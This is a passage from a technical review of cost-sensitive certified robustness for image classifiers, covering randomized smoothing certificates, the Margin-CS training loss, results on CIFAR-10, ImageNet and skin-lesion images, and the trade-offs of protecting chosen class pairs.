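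### Voting over noisy copies

Let $f$ be an ordinary network that returns one class for each input. For every class $k$, smoothing uses the share of noisy copies that $f$ assigns to $k$:

$$h_k(x) = \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=k\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest share. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its prediction stays the same under every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

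$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $p_A$ is the share of the top class and $p_B$ the share of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 becomes about 2.

The proof is short with a later result that Cohen and colleagues mention. Moving the input by a distance $d$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(h_k)$ by at most $d/\sigma$, for any class and any network, because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby inputs largely overlap. At worst, this value falls by $d/\sigma$ for the top class and rises by $d/\sigma$ for its rival, so the top class stays ahead as long as $2d/\sigma$ is smaller than its lead. Solving for $d$ gives the radius. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the two shares alone.

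More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a network with $\sigma = 0.25$ had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3. The base network also has to train on noisy images, or it would classify the noisy copies poorly.

### A radius for each costly target

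The proof compares the top class with one rival, and the rival need not be the runner-up. For an input of true class $y$ that the smoothed classifier gets right, Xin and colleagues define a pairwise radius for one costly target $j$ and a groupwise radius for the whole set of costly targets $\Omega_y$:

$$r_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_y) - \Phi^{-1}(h_j)\right), \qquad r_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_y) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{k\in\Omega_y} h_k\Big)\right)$$

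The three radii always come in the same order. Since $j$ belongs to $\Omega_y$, and $\Omega_y$ contains only wrong classes,

$$h_j \;\le\; \max_{k\in\Omega_y} h_k \;\le\; \max_{k\ne y} h_k$$

and since $\Phi^{-1}$ is increasing and enters each radius with a minus sign,

$$r_{\text{pair}} \;\ge\; r_{\text{group}} \;\ge\; r$$

Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$ and that the classifier labels 60% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph as cat, 30% as dog, 5% as frog, 3% as deer and 2% as truck.

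| Costly targets | Highest costly share | Calculation | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrong class (standard radius) | 0.30 | 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524) | 0.19 |
| Frog and truck | 0.05 | 0.25 × (0.253 + 1.645) | 0.47 |
| Truck only | 0.02 | 0.25 × (0.253 + 2.054) | 0.58 |

All three rows use the same network, without retraining. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 might get this cat classified as a dog but cannot get it classified as a truck. The standard certificate covers less than half that budget, because it also has to rule out misclassification as a dog.

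The choice of certificate also makes a large difference on real images. Xin and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images without misclassification costs. At a budget of 0.5, they could certify 22.3% of cat images against every wrong class, 33.6% against bird, deer and dog, and 50.4% against dog alone.

With only two classes, the only wrong class is also the runner-up, so all three radii are equal. In two-class tasks such as detecting malware or malignancy, the new certificates therefore add nothing to the standard one, and any gain has to come from training.

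### From vote counts to a certificate

Nobody can compute the exact shares, so a tester estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies and allows for sampling error. The tester first chooses an error allowance $\alpha$, the highest acceptable probability that a certificate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.001$ and 100,000 copies. The algorithm of Xin and colleagues then runs as follows:

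1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and take the most common class as the top class.
2. Classify a large number of new copies and count the votes.
3. Compute a standard radius. Find a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$ for the top class with the whole allowance $\alpha$, and assume that all remaining votes could belong to a single rival. This gives $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.
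4. Compute a cost-sensitive radius. Spend $\alpha/2$ on a lower bound for the top class, and divide the other $\alpha/2$ equally among upper bounds for the costly targets. Put the lower bound and the largest upper bound into the groupwise formula.
5. Return the larger radius if it is positive, and otherwise abstain.

The division in step 4 relies on a union bound. If each of five upper bounds fails with probability at most $\alpha/10$, the probability that any of them fails is at most $\alpha/2$. For a single target chosen in advance, one bound can use the whole $\alpha/2$.

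In the cat example, 100,000 copies would give about 60,000 votes for cat and 2,000 for truck. The pairwise radius is then about 0.57, slightly below its true value of 0.58. Step 3 gives about 0.12, well below the true standard radius of 0.19, because it counts the votes for frogs, deer and trucks as votes for dogs.

Merging the rivals also gives no certificate when the top class has less than half of the votes. If cat gets 45%, dog 40% and truck 2%, step 3 gives no radius, while the pairwise radius against truck is about 0.48. For uniform certification, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports an average radius of 0.50 with merged rivals and 0.61 with a separate bound for the runner-up.

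However, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) show in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that an allowance of $\alpha/2$ for the runner-up's separate bound is not enough when the tester picks the runner-up from the counts. They fault earlier work, including the 2024 paper, for how it split the allowance. They instead divide $\alpha$ among all classes, or merge the rare classes into one group so that fewer bounds share it. A defender who names the costly target beforehand avoids this problem.

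Step 3 is still useful when the top class and one costly rival share nearly all the votes. The assumption about the remaining votes is then almost exact, and the lower bound can use the whole allowance. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) noted the same advantage for certificates without costs. Xin and colleagues compared the radii for the network trained on noise alone, with cats as the costly seed class. Step 3 gave the larger radius for 0.9% of images when one target was costly and 22.1% when nine were.

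Returning the larger radius slightly weakens the guarantee, because their proof covers each radius separately but the algorithm chooses between them after seeing the votes. The result is wrong only if the lower bound from step 3 fails, with probability at most $\alpha$, or an upper bound from step 4 fails, with probability at most $\alpha/2$. The error probability is therefore guaranteed to be at most $1.5\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$, or 0.15% instead of 0.1%. Running the algorithm with $2\alpha/3$ in place of $\alpha$ would fix this and barely change the radii.

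The algorithm uses the true class to find the costly targets, but the true class is known only in testing, not in deployment. Suppose a deployed system labels a photograph "truck", and the costly mistake would be to take a cat for a truck. The defender then needs to know whether the network would have predicted "cat" for any image within the budget. The same formula can be used to check this, with truck as the top class and cat as the rival. A deployed system therefore needs the costs in the column of the predicted class.

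### The Margin-CS loss

Xin and colleagues also train networks to have large cost-sensitive radii. Their method, Margin-CS, builds on MACER, a uniform method from 2020 that adds the certified radius to the training loss and needs no attack. For costs on whole seed classes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[-\log h_y(x)\big] + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\big[L_M(r;\,0,\gamma_1)\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{costly}}\big[L_M(r_{\text{group}};\,-\gamma_2,\gamma_2)\big]$$

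where "costly" refers to images from costly seed classes and "other" to the rest. The margin loss is

$$L_M(r;\,l,u) = \begin{cases} u-r & \text{if } l \le r \le u \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cross-entropy term trains the network to classify all noisy images correctly. The $\lambda_1$ term enlarges the standard radius of images from the other classes. It excludes misclassified images, whose radius is negative under the formula, and images whose radius is already above $\gamma_1$.

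The $\lambda_2$ term enlarges the groupwise radius of costly images. Its range extends below zero, so it also acts on costly images that the network misclassifies. Xin and colleagues set $\gamma_1 = 4$ and $\gamma_2 = 16$. A limit of 16 is far beyond any radius that smoothing can certify at their noise level, so the term probably acts on nearly every costly image, and its main effect is then to treat the costly classes differently from the others.

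Vote counts have no useful gradient, so during training the method replaces the shares $h_k$ with average softmax probabilities over a few noisy copies.

The loss needs one change when only a single pair is costly, such as cat mistaken for dog. The paper's definition of the groupwise radius compares the costly target with whichever class has the highest probability, so the network can enlarge the radius by giving cats a high probability of being frogs. To prevent this, Xin and colleagues apply the $\lambda_1$ term to all images, including the costly ones. For cats, that term rewards the network for putting "cat" ahead of every other class.

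### Results on CIFAR-10

The baselines include SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier by attacking the prediction averaged over noisy copies. The reweighted version gives images from costly seed classes a larger weight in the loss. All networks in the table are 56-layer residual networks with $\sigma = 0.5$. The percentages are the shares of costly images certified at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

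| Costly confusions | MACER | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv, reweighted | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat taken for dog | 54.3% | 57.1% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Cat taken for bird, deer or dog | 38.5% | 38.7% | 75.3% | 82.2% |
| Cat taken for any other class | 27.3% | 27.1% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Bird or deer taken for any other class | 29.1% | 38.2% | 47.1% | 46.8% |

Clean accuracy hardly differs between the methods. When the chosen pair was cat misclassified as dog, it was 66.9% with SmoothAdv, 66.1% with reweighting and 67.3% with Margin-CS. Across the table, it stayed between 64.9% and 67.6%.

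Reweighting alone accounts for most of Margin-CS's improvement over SmoothAdv. It brings 23.3 of the 35.3 points (66%) for cats mistaken for dogs. It accounts for 84% of the improvement for three costly targets and 74% for cats mistaken for any other class, and for birds and deer the reweighted network is slightly ahead of Margin-CS. The remaining 12 points for the single pair are still substantial, but Margin-CS differs from SmoothAdv in more than its treatment of costs, so a reweighted version of MACER would be needed to show how much of that gain comes from the cost-sensitive radius.

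Xin and colleagues tried weights from 1.0 to 2.0 for the costly images and found 1.1 best in nearly all cases. The effective weight is much larger under the loss they print, which averages separately over costly and other images before adding the two averages. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats and 45,000 of everything else, so a weight of 1.1 on the average for cats gives each cat image almost ten times the weight of any other image. However, they write that a weight of 1 gives the standard loss, which would be true only without the separate averages.

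Most of the gain comes from classifying more unaltered cat images correctly. MACER misclassified 40.1% of them, and misclassified images never count as certified here, so even perfect resistance to attacks could not have raised its certified share above 59.9%. It certified 54.3% against dogs, about nine in ten of the cats it classified correctly. Margin-CS certified 92.4%, so it must have classified at least that share correctly.

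Small differences between methods may be due to chance. Margin-CS certified 58.3% of cats against all other classes in a search over $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, but 62.8% in the main results, apparently with the same settings.

### Imagenette and ImageNet

Imagenette is a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Its images are 160 pixels square, so they have 25 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10. The best uniform method certified 90.2% of gas pump images against being mistaken for a church, the best reweighted method 91.1% and Margin-CS 93.8%. There was more room for improvement in certifying gas pumps against being mistaken for any other class, where the corresponding figures were 64.6%, 73.3% and 81.1%.

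The appendix extends the tests to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with a budget of 0.5. The table gives the certified share for the costly seed classes, with overall clean accuracy in brackets.

| Costly seed class | MACER | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv, reweighted | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 66% (58.5%) | 70% (57.1%) | 76% (50.6%) | 84% (53.4%) |
| Traffic light | 62% (58.5%) | 67% (57.1%) | 78% (52.4%) | 76% (53.6%) |
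| Two kinds of lizard | 40% (58.5%) | 38% (57.1%) | 41% (50.4%) | 61% (54.2%) |

Margin-CS does best on street signs and lizards but not on traffic lights, although Xin and colleagues write that it consistently achieves the best cost-sensitive robustness. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images of each class, so the two-point difference for traffic lights is one image. The much larger gain for lizards is more convincing. A stronger argument for smoothing than any single percentage is that no earlier certified method for cost matrices could handle images of this size.

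### Comparison with convex relaxation

Xin and colleagues also ran Zhang and Evans's method on CIFAR-10. It certified 92.4% of the costly images with a clean accuracy of 61.2%, while Margin-CS certified 93.5% with a clean accuracy of 80.9%. The Margin-CS figures match its results for cats misclassified as dogs when $\sigma$ and the budget are both 0.25, half the values in the CIFAR-10 table.

Smoothing and convex relaxation certify practically equal shares, so smoothing's advantage is its clean accuracy, which is 20 points higher. The larger network that smoothing allows probably explains a good part of this difference. However, convex relaxation proves its bound with certainty, while smoothing leaves a small probability of error.

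### The skin lesion test

The medical experiment uses HAM10000, a set of 10,015 close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions in seven classes. Xin and colleagues merged the classes into benign and malignant, and assigned the higher cost to mistaking a malignant lesion for a benign one. At a budget of 0.5, Margin-CS certified 34.4% of the costly images and the best uniform method certified 21.1%. In an earlier version of the experiment, where only that mistake had a cost, the figures were 42.7% and 25.0%. Reweighted SmoothAdv reached 40.1% in that version, so most of the gain again came from reweighting. However, the overall accuracy of reweighted SmoothAdv was 78.3%, compared with 83.1% for Margin-CS.

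The appendix contains a serious error in its description of the malignant classes. It lists dermatofibroma twice, once with 1,113 images and once with 115, leaves out melanoma, and names dermatofibroma and basal cell carcinoma as the malignant classes. But Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, describe dermatofibroma as benign and melanoma as the deadliest type of skin cancer. The class sizes in *Skin cancer classification leveraging multi-directional compact convolutional neural network ensembles* show that the 1,113 images are the melanomas.

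The published results suggest that the mistake is only in the text. One uniformly trained network mentioned earlier had 83.1% accuracy but recognised only 0.8% of malignant lesions. If melanoma and basal cell carcinoma are the malignant classes, they make up 16.2% of the images, so a network with that recall could reach at most 83.9% accuracy. Counting dermatofibroma as malignant too would lower the limit to 82.7%, below the reported figure. If only dermatofibroma and basal cell carcinoma were malignant, the network must have wrongly flagged about 11% of benign lesions as malignant while missing nearly every malignant one. Melanoma and basal cell carcinoma therefore fit best, assuming that the test images have the same mix of classes as the whole set.

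Xin and colleagues also make a debatable choice in counting actinic keratoses, a class of 327 images, as benign. Tschandl and colleagues say the class contains non-invasive variants of squamous cell carcinoma that may become invasive, though some doctors regard them only as precursors of cancer. *Explainable AI-Based Skin Cancer Detection* puts the class in the malignant group. Under that grouping, Margin-CS was trained to treat some malignant lesions as benign.

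Margin-CS missed 59% of malignant lesions with no attacker present (a recall of 41.3%), and 52% of its malignant labels were correct. About five sixths of the malignant lesions it recognised also had a certificate, so ordinary mistakes were a much larger problem than attacks.

For comparison, the paper reports that an ordinary network has a precision (the share of its malignant labels that were correct) of 3.4% and a recall of 39.3%. These figures cannot both be right if 16.2% of the images are malignant. With a recall of 39.3%, precision would be at least 7.1% even if the network labelled every benign lesion malignant. Xin and colleagues probably swapped the two numbers. A recall of 3.4% would fit a network that favours the common benign class, and would make the improvement to 41.3% much larger.

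Since this test has only two classes, a defender could also favour malignant lesions without retraining, by lowering the share of votes needed to flag one. If the threshold is $\tau$ and a lesion gets a share $p$ of malignant votes, it stays flagged within a radius of

$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a lesion with 30% malignant votes counts as benign under a majority vote, but a system with a 10% threshold flags it, and no perturbation smaller than 0.38 can prevent that. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses a threshold in this way to guarantee that a filter keeps flagging unsafe inputs, and extends the certificate to attackers who alter an image and its text together. Xin and colleagues' comparison would be more informative with such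 a baseline, because lowering a threshold takes far less computation than training a new network.

### Distance, chance and computing time

The guarantee covers perturbations within an $\ell_2$ radius, and a radius of 0.5 is small if the attacker may change every pixel. On CIFAR-10, it guarantees safety only up to an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 2.3/255, because $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$ is about 0.009. For ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, that budget is a third of one brightness step (1/255). Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, but Xin and colleagues used the same $\sigma$ and $\ell_2$ budget for all image sizes in their main experiments.

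The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the right label, a few in every hundred thousand further copies might still get a wrong one. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this caps the standard radius at about 1.9. In Xin and colleagues' tests, cost-sensitive training helped most at budgets up to 1, and every method failed at budgets well above 1.5.

A deployed classifier usually votes with fewer noisy copies of an image than a certificate needs, and it abstains when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied, even within the certified radius. Abstaining may be acceptable in a clinic, where a doctor can look at the image. A malware filter needs a rule for files on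 which it abstains, and if it lets them through, an attacker can get malware past it by forcing an abstention.

Certification is slow because every noisy copy needs its own pass through the network. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours, as *RRISE* (2026) also calculates. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares of all classes directly, then calibrates its predictions to give radii that hold with high probability. A pairwise radius requires these same shares, so the approach should extend to cost matrices, with a new calibration for the costly pairs.

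In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the class probabilities. This cuts the computation needed for a certificate by nearly a factor of ten and removes the need to train on noise.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. Their test approves or rejects a prediction with one network pass. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, it approved 56.1% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% with 1,950 passes. Using the full certificate only for images that the test rejected raised the share to 72.4%, with an average of 779 passes. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs will have a prediction that an attacker changed and the test approved. This doesn't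 hold for each class separately, so if a costly class makes up less than 5% of the inputs, the test could fail on every one of them and still meet the guarantee. A defender would have to calibrate the test separately on costly inputs.

None of these 2026 methods was built for a cost matrix. Xin and colleagues warn that, with a full matrix, the computation for their own method can grow with the square of the number of classes. The pairwise algorithm, as printed, draws new noisy copies for every target, so checking one ImageNet photograph against all 999 wrong classes would repeat an already long calculation 999 times. A tester could reuse one set of votes for all the targets, but would then have to split the error allowance among them if all the guarantees must hold together. Splitting it would weaken the guarantees only slightly, because the upper bounds grow slowly as the allowance shrinks.

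## What protecting chosen pairs costs elsewhere

Training a network to resist attacks on chosen class pairs may lower its clean accuracy, lower its overall robust accuracy, or make particular unprotected pairs more vulnerable. The reverse of a protected pair is most at risk. For example, protecting cats from being misclassified as dogs moves the boundary away from the cats and toward the dogs, which makes dogs easier to misclassify as cats.

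Each of these figures is a poor guide to the others. An undefended network usually has better clean accuracy than a defended one but almost no robust accuracy. Overall robust accuracy can also stay the same while the robustness of individual pairs changes. In the earlier example, an attacker can make the network mistake 60 of 100 cats for dogs, and can make it mistake 40 of those 60 for frogs as well. A defence that stops every cat from being mistaken for a frog leaves the robust accuracy for cats at 40%, because all 60 can still be mistaken for dogs. Robust accuracy also stays at 40% if a defence makes the same 60 cats vulnerable to being mistaken for trucks.

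### A trade-off in one dimension

The simplest case has two equally common classes, A and B, whose inputs are single numbers. Each class follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, with its mean at −2 for A and at 2 for B. The classifier predicts B for every number above a threshold $t$, and an attacker can shift any number by up to $\epsilon$. The attack moves every A upwards and every B downwards, so the means are in effect $-m$ and $m$, with $m = 2-\epsilon$. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations, the errors under attack are

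$$P(A \to B) = 1-\Phi(t+m), \qquad P(B \to A) = \Phi(t-m)$$

Let an A taken for a B cost $r$ and the reverse cost 1. The average cost is lowest where a small move of the threshold saves as much on one class as it loses on the other. With $\varphi$ for the height of the bell curve, that condition is

$$r\,\varphi(t+m) = \varphi(t-m)$$

The ratio of the two heights is $e^{2mt}$, which gives

$$t = \frac{\ln r}{2(2-\epsilon)}$$

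With equal costs, the best threshold is 0. The table shows what changes when the cost of misclassifying an A as a B rises from 1 to 10.

| Attacker's shift | Best threshold | A taken for B | B taken for A | Average error under attack | Average clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 2.3% → 0.5% | 2.3% → 7.7% | 2.3% → 4.1% | 2.3% → 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 6.7% → 1.2% | 6.7% → 23.2% | 6.7% → 12.2% | 2.3% → 5.6% |
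| 1.0 | 1.15 | 15.9% → 1.6% | 15.9% → 56.0% | 15.9% → 28.8% | 2.3% → 9.9% |

A shift of 0.5 lowers the average cost per input from 0.37 to 0.17, so it is worth making by the defender's own costs. But it also makes the reverse pair more than three times as vulnerable and lowers both clean accuracy and overall robust accuracy.

Protecting class A causes more errors elsewhere when the attacker is stronger. At a shift of 1.0, the average error under attack rises by 12.9 points, compared with 5.5 at a shift of 0.5, and the classifier misclassifies more than half of class B. At either shift, the new threshold loses about three Bs for each A it saves, but the stronger attack leaves more As to save. The difference is clearer when the defender requires the same protection against both attackers. Holding the A-to-B error at 1.2% exposes 23.2% of class B at a shift of 0.5 and 60.5% at a shift of 1.0.

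The attack has the same effect as a more extreme cost ratio. At a shift of 1.0, a cost ratio of 10 puts the threshold where a ratio of 100 would put it without an attack. As the shift approaches 2, the threshold goes to infinity and the classifier labels everything A.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved the same formula with class sizes in place of costs. A class ten times as common moves the threshold exactly as far as a class whose errors cost ten times as much. Their result holds for $\ell_2$ attackers in any number of dimensions. They also showed that for every possible classifier, there is a simple threshold that does at least as well on both classes under attack, so more data, a larger network or better training would not remove the trade-off. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness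 Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) finds that the best classifier under attack is also linear when the two clouds of points are stretched or tilted.

Protecting one pair of classes can greatly reduce accuracy on a third. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes whose inputs follow bell curves in a row, where the outer classes each make up 35% of the inputs and the middle one 30%. A classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust there than the one with the best clean accuracy. If the classes were equally common, weighting errors on the outer classes about a sixth more heavily than errors on the middle one would have the same effect. The best classifier can also change abruptly when the data or the attack budget changes slightly, so a small increase in one weight could result in a classifier that never predicts an unprotected class.

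### Does dropping harmless pairs free capacity?

Zhang and Evans's argument about wasted capacity is more hopeful. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A network of a given size can resist only so many confusions.
2. Uniform training uses a large part of this capacity on pairs whose confusion does little harm.
3. Leaving those pairs out of the training objective frees the capacity they took up.
4. Training then uses the freed capacity to protect the costly pairs.

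Step 1 has good support from Mądry and colleagues' small networks, which sometimes predicted one class for every input. But the data can limit robustness too, as well as the network's size. The trade-off in one dimension comes from the overlap of the classes, and Zhang and Evans cite a proof by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody that for some kinds of data, no classifier with a constant rate of ordinary errors can be robust overall.

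Step 2 is mostly an assertion. Uniform training did improve all 90 pairs of digits, including the harmless ones, but nobody has measured how much capacity each pair takes up. A pair as easy to separate as 1 and 9 may need very little.

The best evidence for step 3 is that clean error on CIFAR-10 fell by up to seven points when Zhang and Evans dropped most of the pairs, though their uniform loss also lacked a term for clean accuracy. A result about training images counts against the step. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) uses a simple attack to find the images that are easiest to fool, then trains adversarially on those and normally on the rest. The network ends up about as robust as with full adversarial training, in half to less than a third of the time. If robustness had to be learned separately for each image, leaving many images out should have made the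 network less robust. Robustness therefore seems to carry over from one image to another. Whether it also carries over between class pairs is untested, but if it does, dropping a pair frees less than the argument assumes.

Both freed capacity and a shifted boundary would explain the larger gains for sparse cost matrices that step 4 relies on, so a large gain on the costly pair is not evidence of freed capacity. The one-dimensional classifier has a single adjustable number and no capacity to free, yet a cost ratio of 10 cut its A-to-B error by 83% at a shift of 0.5. That is within the range of reductions, 66% to 94%, that Zhang and Evans reported for single pairs, rows and columns of digits.

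The reverse pair can help distinguish the two explanations. It gets worse if the boundary has merely moved, but it can stay the same while the costly pair improves if the network has learned to separate the classes better. Network size offers another test, because a gain from freed capacity should shrink as the network grows, while a gain from a shifted boundary need not. Zhang and Evans used one architecture for each dataset, so their results can't show how the gain changes with network size.

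### Overall robustness in Wasserstein PGD

Terzi and colleagues report errors under attack for all classes together. Raising the exponent in Wasserstein PGD directs the training attack more strongly towards high-cost, dissimilar classes. The table gives the results for their smaller network at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Lower values of the cost-weighted score $S$ are better.

| Exponent | CIFAR-10, error under attack | CIFAR-10, $S$ | Tiny ImageNet, error under attack | Tiny ImageNet, $S$ |
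|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 34.5% | −0.14 | 70.4% | not reported |
| 1 | 34.6% | −0.26 | 70.2% | −6.33 |
| 2.5 | 35.0% | −0.34 | 73.6% | −12.45 |
| 10 | 39.8% | −0.53 | 92.6% | −55.17 |

On CIFAR-10, going from ordinary PGD to an exponent of 2.5 lowers robust accuracy by half a point and brings half of the total improvement in the score. Going from 2.5 to 10 brings the other half but lowers robust accuracy by almost five more points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, robust accuracy already falls by about three points at an exponent of 2.5. At 10, the network classifies only 7.4% of attacked images correctly, although its score is much better.

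Clean accuracy moved in the opposite direction. Ordinary adversarial training had raised this network's clean error from 4.4% to 14.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.7% to 55.3% on Tiny ImageNet. Terzi and colleagues found that a higher exponent recovers some of the lost accuracy, because the network keeps more of its ability to tell similar classes apart. Judged by clean accuracy alone, the network would therefore appear to be improving.

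The reported error rates under attack may even be too low, because the attack used to measure them maximises the cost-weighted loss. This pushes inputs towards dissimilar classes, where the network is strongest. An ordinary untargeted attack would push them towards the similar classes that a high exponent leaves undefended, and could well find more errors.

### Clean accuracy in Margin-CS

Xin and colleagues raised $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the weights of the two radius terms, together. The costly class is apparently cats in CIFAR-10, with the same cost for misclassifying a cat as any other class.

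| Both weights | Clean accuracy | Costly images certified | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 22% | 5.15 |
| 2 | 68% | 45% | 3.62 |
| 3 | 67% | 51% | 3.41 |
| 4 | 63% | 73% | 1.60 |
| 5 | 60% | 76% | 1.37 |
| 6 | 58% | 81% | 1.05 |

The first 29 points of certified robustness lowered clean accuracy by two points, and the next 30 lowered it by another nine. Xin and colleagues chose a weight of 3, just before accuracy starts to fall faster.

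The average understates the loss to the other classes because it includes cats, which make up a tenth of the test images. Even if the network with a weight of 1 recognised every cat, it must have classified at least about 66% of the other images correctly. The network with a weight of 6 recognised at least the 81% of cats that it certified, so it classified at most about 55% of the other images correctly. Clean accuracy on the nine unprotected classes taken together therefore fell by at least ten points.

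A second experiment in the same appendix comes closer to showing that classes compete for robustness itself. With the limit on the radii of cats ($\gamma_2$) at 16, raising the limit for the other classes ($\gamma_1$) from 2 to 8 cut the certified share of cats from 70.5% to 46.3%. Three other limits for cats gave similar drops, of 22 to 30 points. Clean accuracy stayed between 63% and 67.3% throughout, so it barely reflects this tradeoff. The table doesn't include the certified share of the other classes, so we don't know how much robustness they gained as cats lost theirs.

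On ImageNet, the loss in clean accuracy looks large for the protection gained. With street signs as the cost-sensitive class, Margin-CS had 5.1 points less clean accuracy than MACER, or 2,550 more mistakes over the 50,000 validation photographs, and certified nine more of the 50 street signs. That trade is worthwhile only if, under the cost matrix, certifying one more street sign is worth almost 300 ordinary mistakes. More careful tuning might avoid some of the loss. The reweighted methods, which are simpler, had even lower clean accuracy.

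### The missing overall robust accuracy

Neither of the two main certified studies reports overall robust accuracy in its headline tables. Zhang and Evans report clean error alongside the cost-sensitive robust error or the robust cost. The only overall robust error in their paper, 13.80% on MNIST, is for the uniform network.

The figure is probably much higher for the cost-sensitive networks. Their loss has no robustness term for pairs with zero cost, so when the only costly error is mistaking a 4 for a 9, training does not directly strengthen the guarantees for the other 89 pairs. Without robust training, no digit had a guarantee for any pair. Some protection might carry over from the chosen pair to the others, as it seems to between training images, but a great deal would have to carry over to keep the overall error near 13.80%.

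Xin and colleagues' "certified overall accuracy" column counts every test image that is classified correctly with a certified radius above 0. Any correct prediction meets that condition unless the vote is too close to call, so the column is in effect clean accuracy. Most papers on smoothing use the term for the share of all test images that are classified correctly and certified at the full budget, which here is 0.5. The two measures can differ greatly. At a radius of 0.5, the gap was 18 points for one of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet networks.

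The appendix plots the certified radii of images from the unprotected classes. Xin and colleagues write that these radii improve less than those of costly images, which would mean that they don't get worse. However, the caption says that the plots show the groupwise radius, which requires at least one costly target. An unprotected class has none, so it is hard to know what was plotted.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that other classes "may be sacrificed to some extent". They say in their abstract that their networks have better average accuracy over all classes under attack than existing models. But their tables cover only the protected classes, and an average over ten networks, each tested on the class it protects, is not the overall accuracy of any one network.

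The way researchers choose their final networks makes the omission worse. Zhang and Evans limited only clean error, and Xin and colleagues likewise looked for high cost-sensitive robustness at a clean accuracy close to that of the uniform methods. Choosing networks this way nearly guarantees reasonable clean accuracy but doesn't limit how much robustness the unprotected pairs lose, so the harm from protecting chosen pairs is most likely to appear there.

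### Where the errors went

Two studies publish results for every class pair, but only as coloured grids in figures. Zhang and Evans show the certified errors of all 90 pairs for the cheque forger's matrix, its mirror image and the CIFAR-10 task that protects vehicles, along with the grids for the uniform networks. They discuss only the pairs that have a cost.

Such a grid gives only limits on overall robust accuracy, because one image can fail for several target classes. The robust error of a class is at least the largest entry in its row and at most the sum of the row. Of the 100 cats at the start of this section, 60 can become dogs and 40 can become frogs, so the limits are 60% and 100%. The true figure is 60%.

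Xin and colleagues compared MACER with Margin-CS on CIFAR-10, with cats as the costly seed class. On unaltered images, the share of cats that the network got wrong fell from 40.1% with MACER to 11.1% with Margin-CS. The share of dogs taken for cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, while the share of dogs taken for anything else fell from 17.4% to 9.2%. They report a similar pattern under attack, with fewer errors on cats and more on dogs.

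Each class has 1,000 test images, so the network classified 290 more cats and 225 fewer dogs correctly. If these are the networks from the main results, overall clean accuracy rose from 65.9% to 67.5%, or by 160 images, so the other eight classes together gained about 95 correct classifications. A shifted boundary explains most of the change between cats and dogs, though it doesn't easily explain why the total improved. Freed capacity is one possibility, but the two training losses also differ in other ways, and MACER may not have made the best use of its network.

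Xin and colleagues consider the extra errors on dogs acceptable as long as the overall error rate stays under control. Their cost matrix supports this view, since it assigns zero cost to mistaking a dog for a cat. But that zero means that attackers have no reason to cause the mistake, and these mistakes happen without an attacker. In a malware detector, the same change would raise the share of harmless programs flagged as malicious from about one in seven to almost one in two, even when nobody is attacking, and most users would switch the detector off.

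## How to compare with uniform defences

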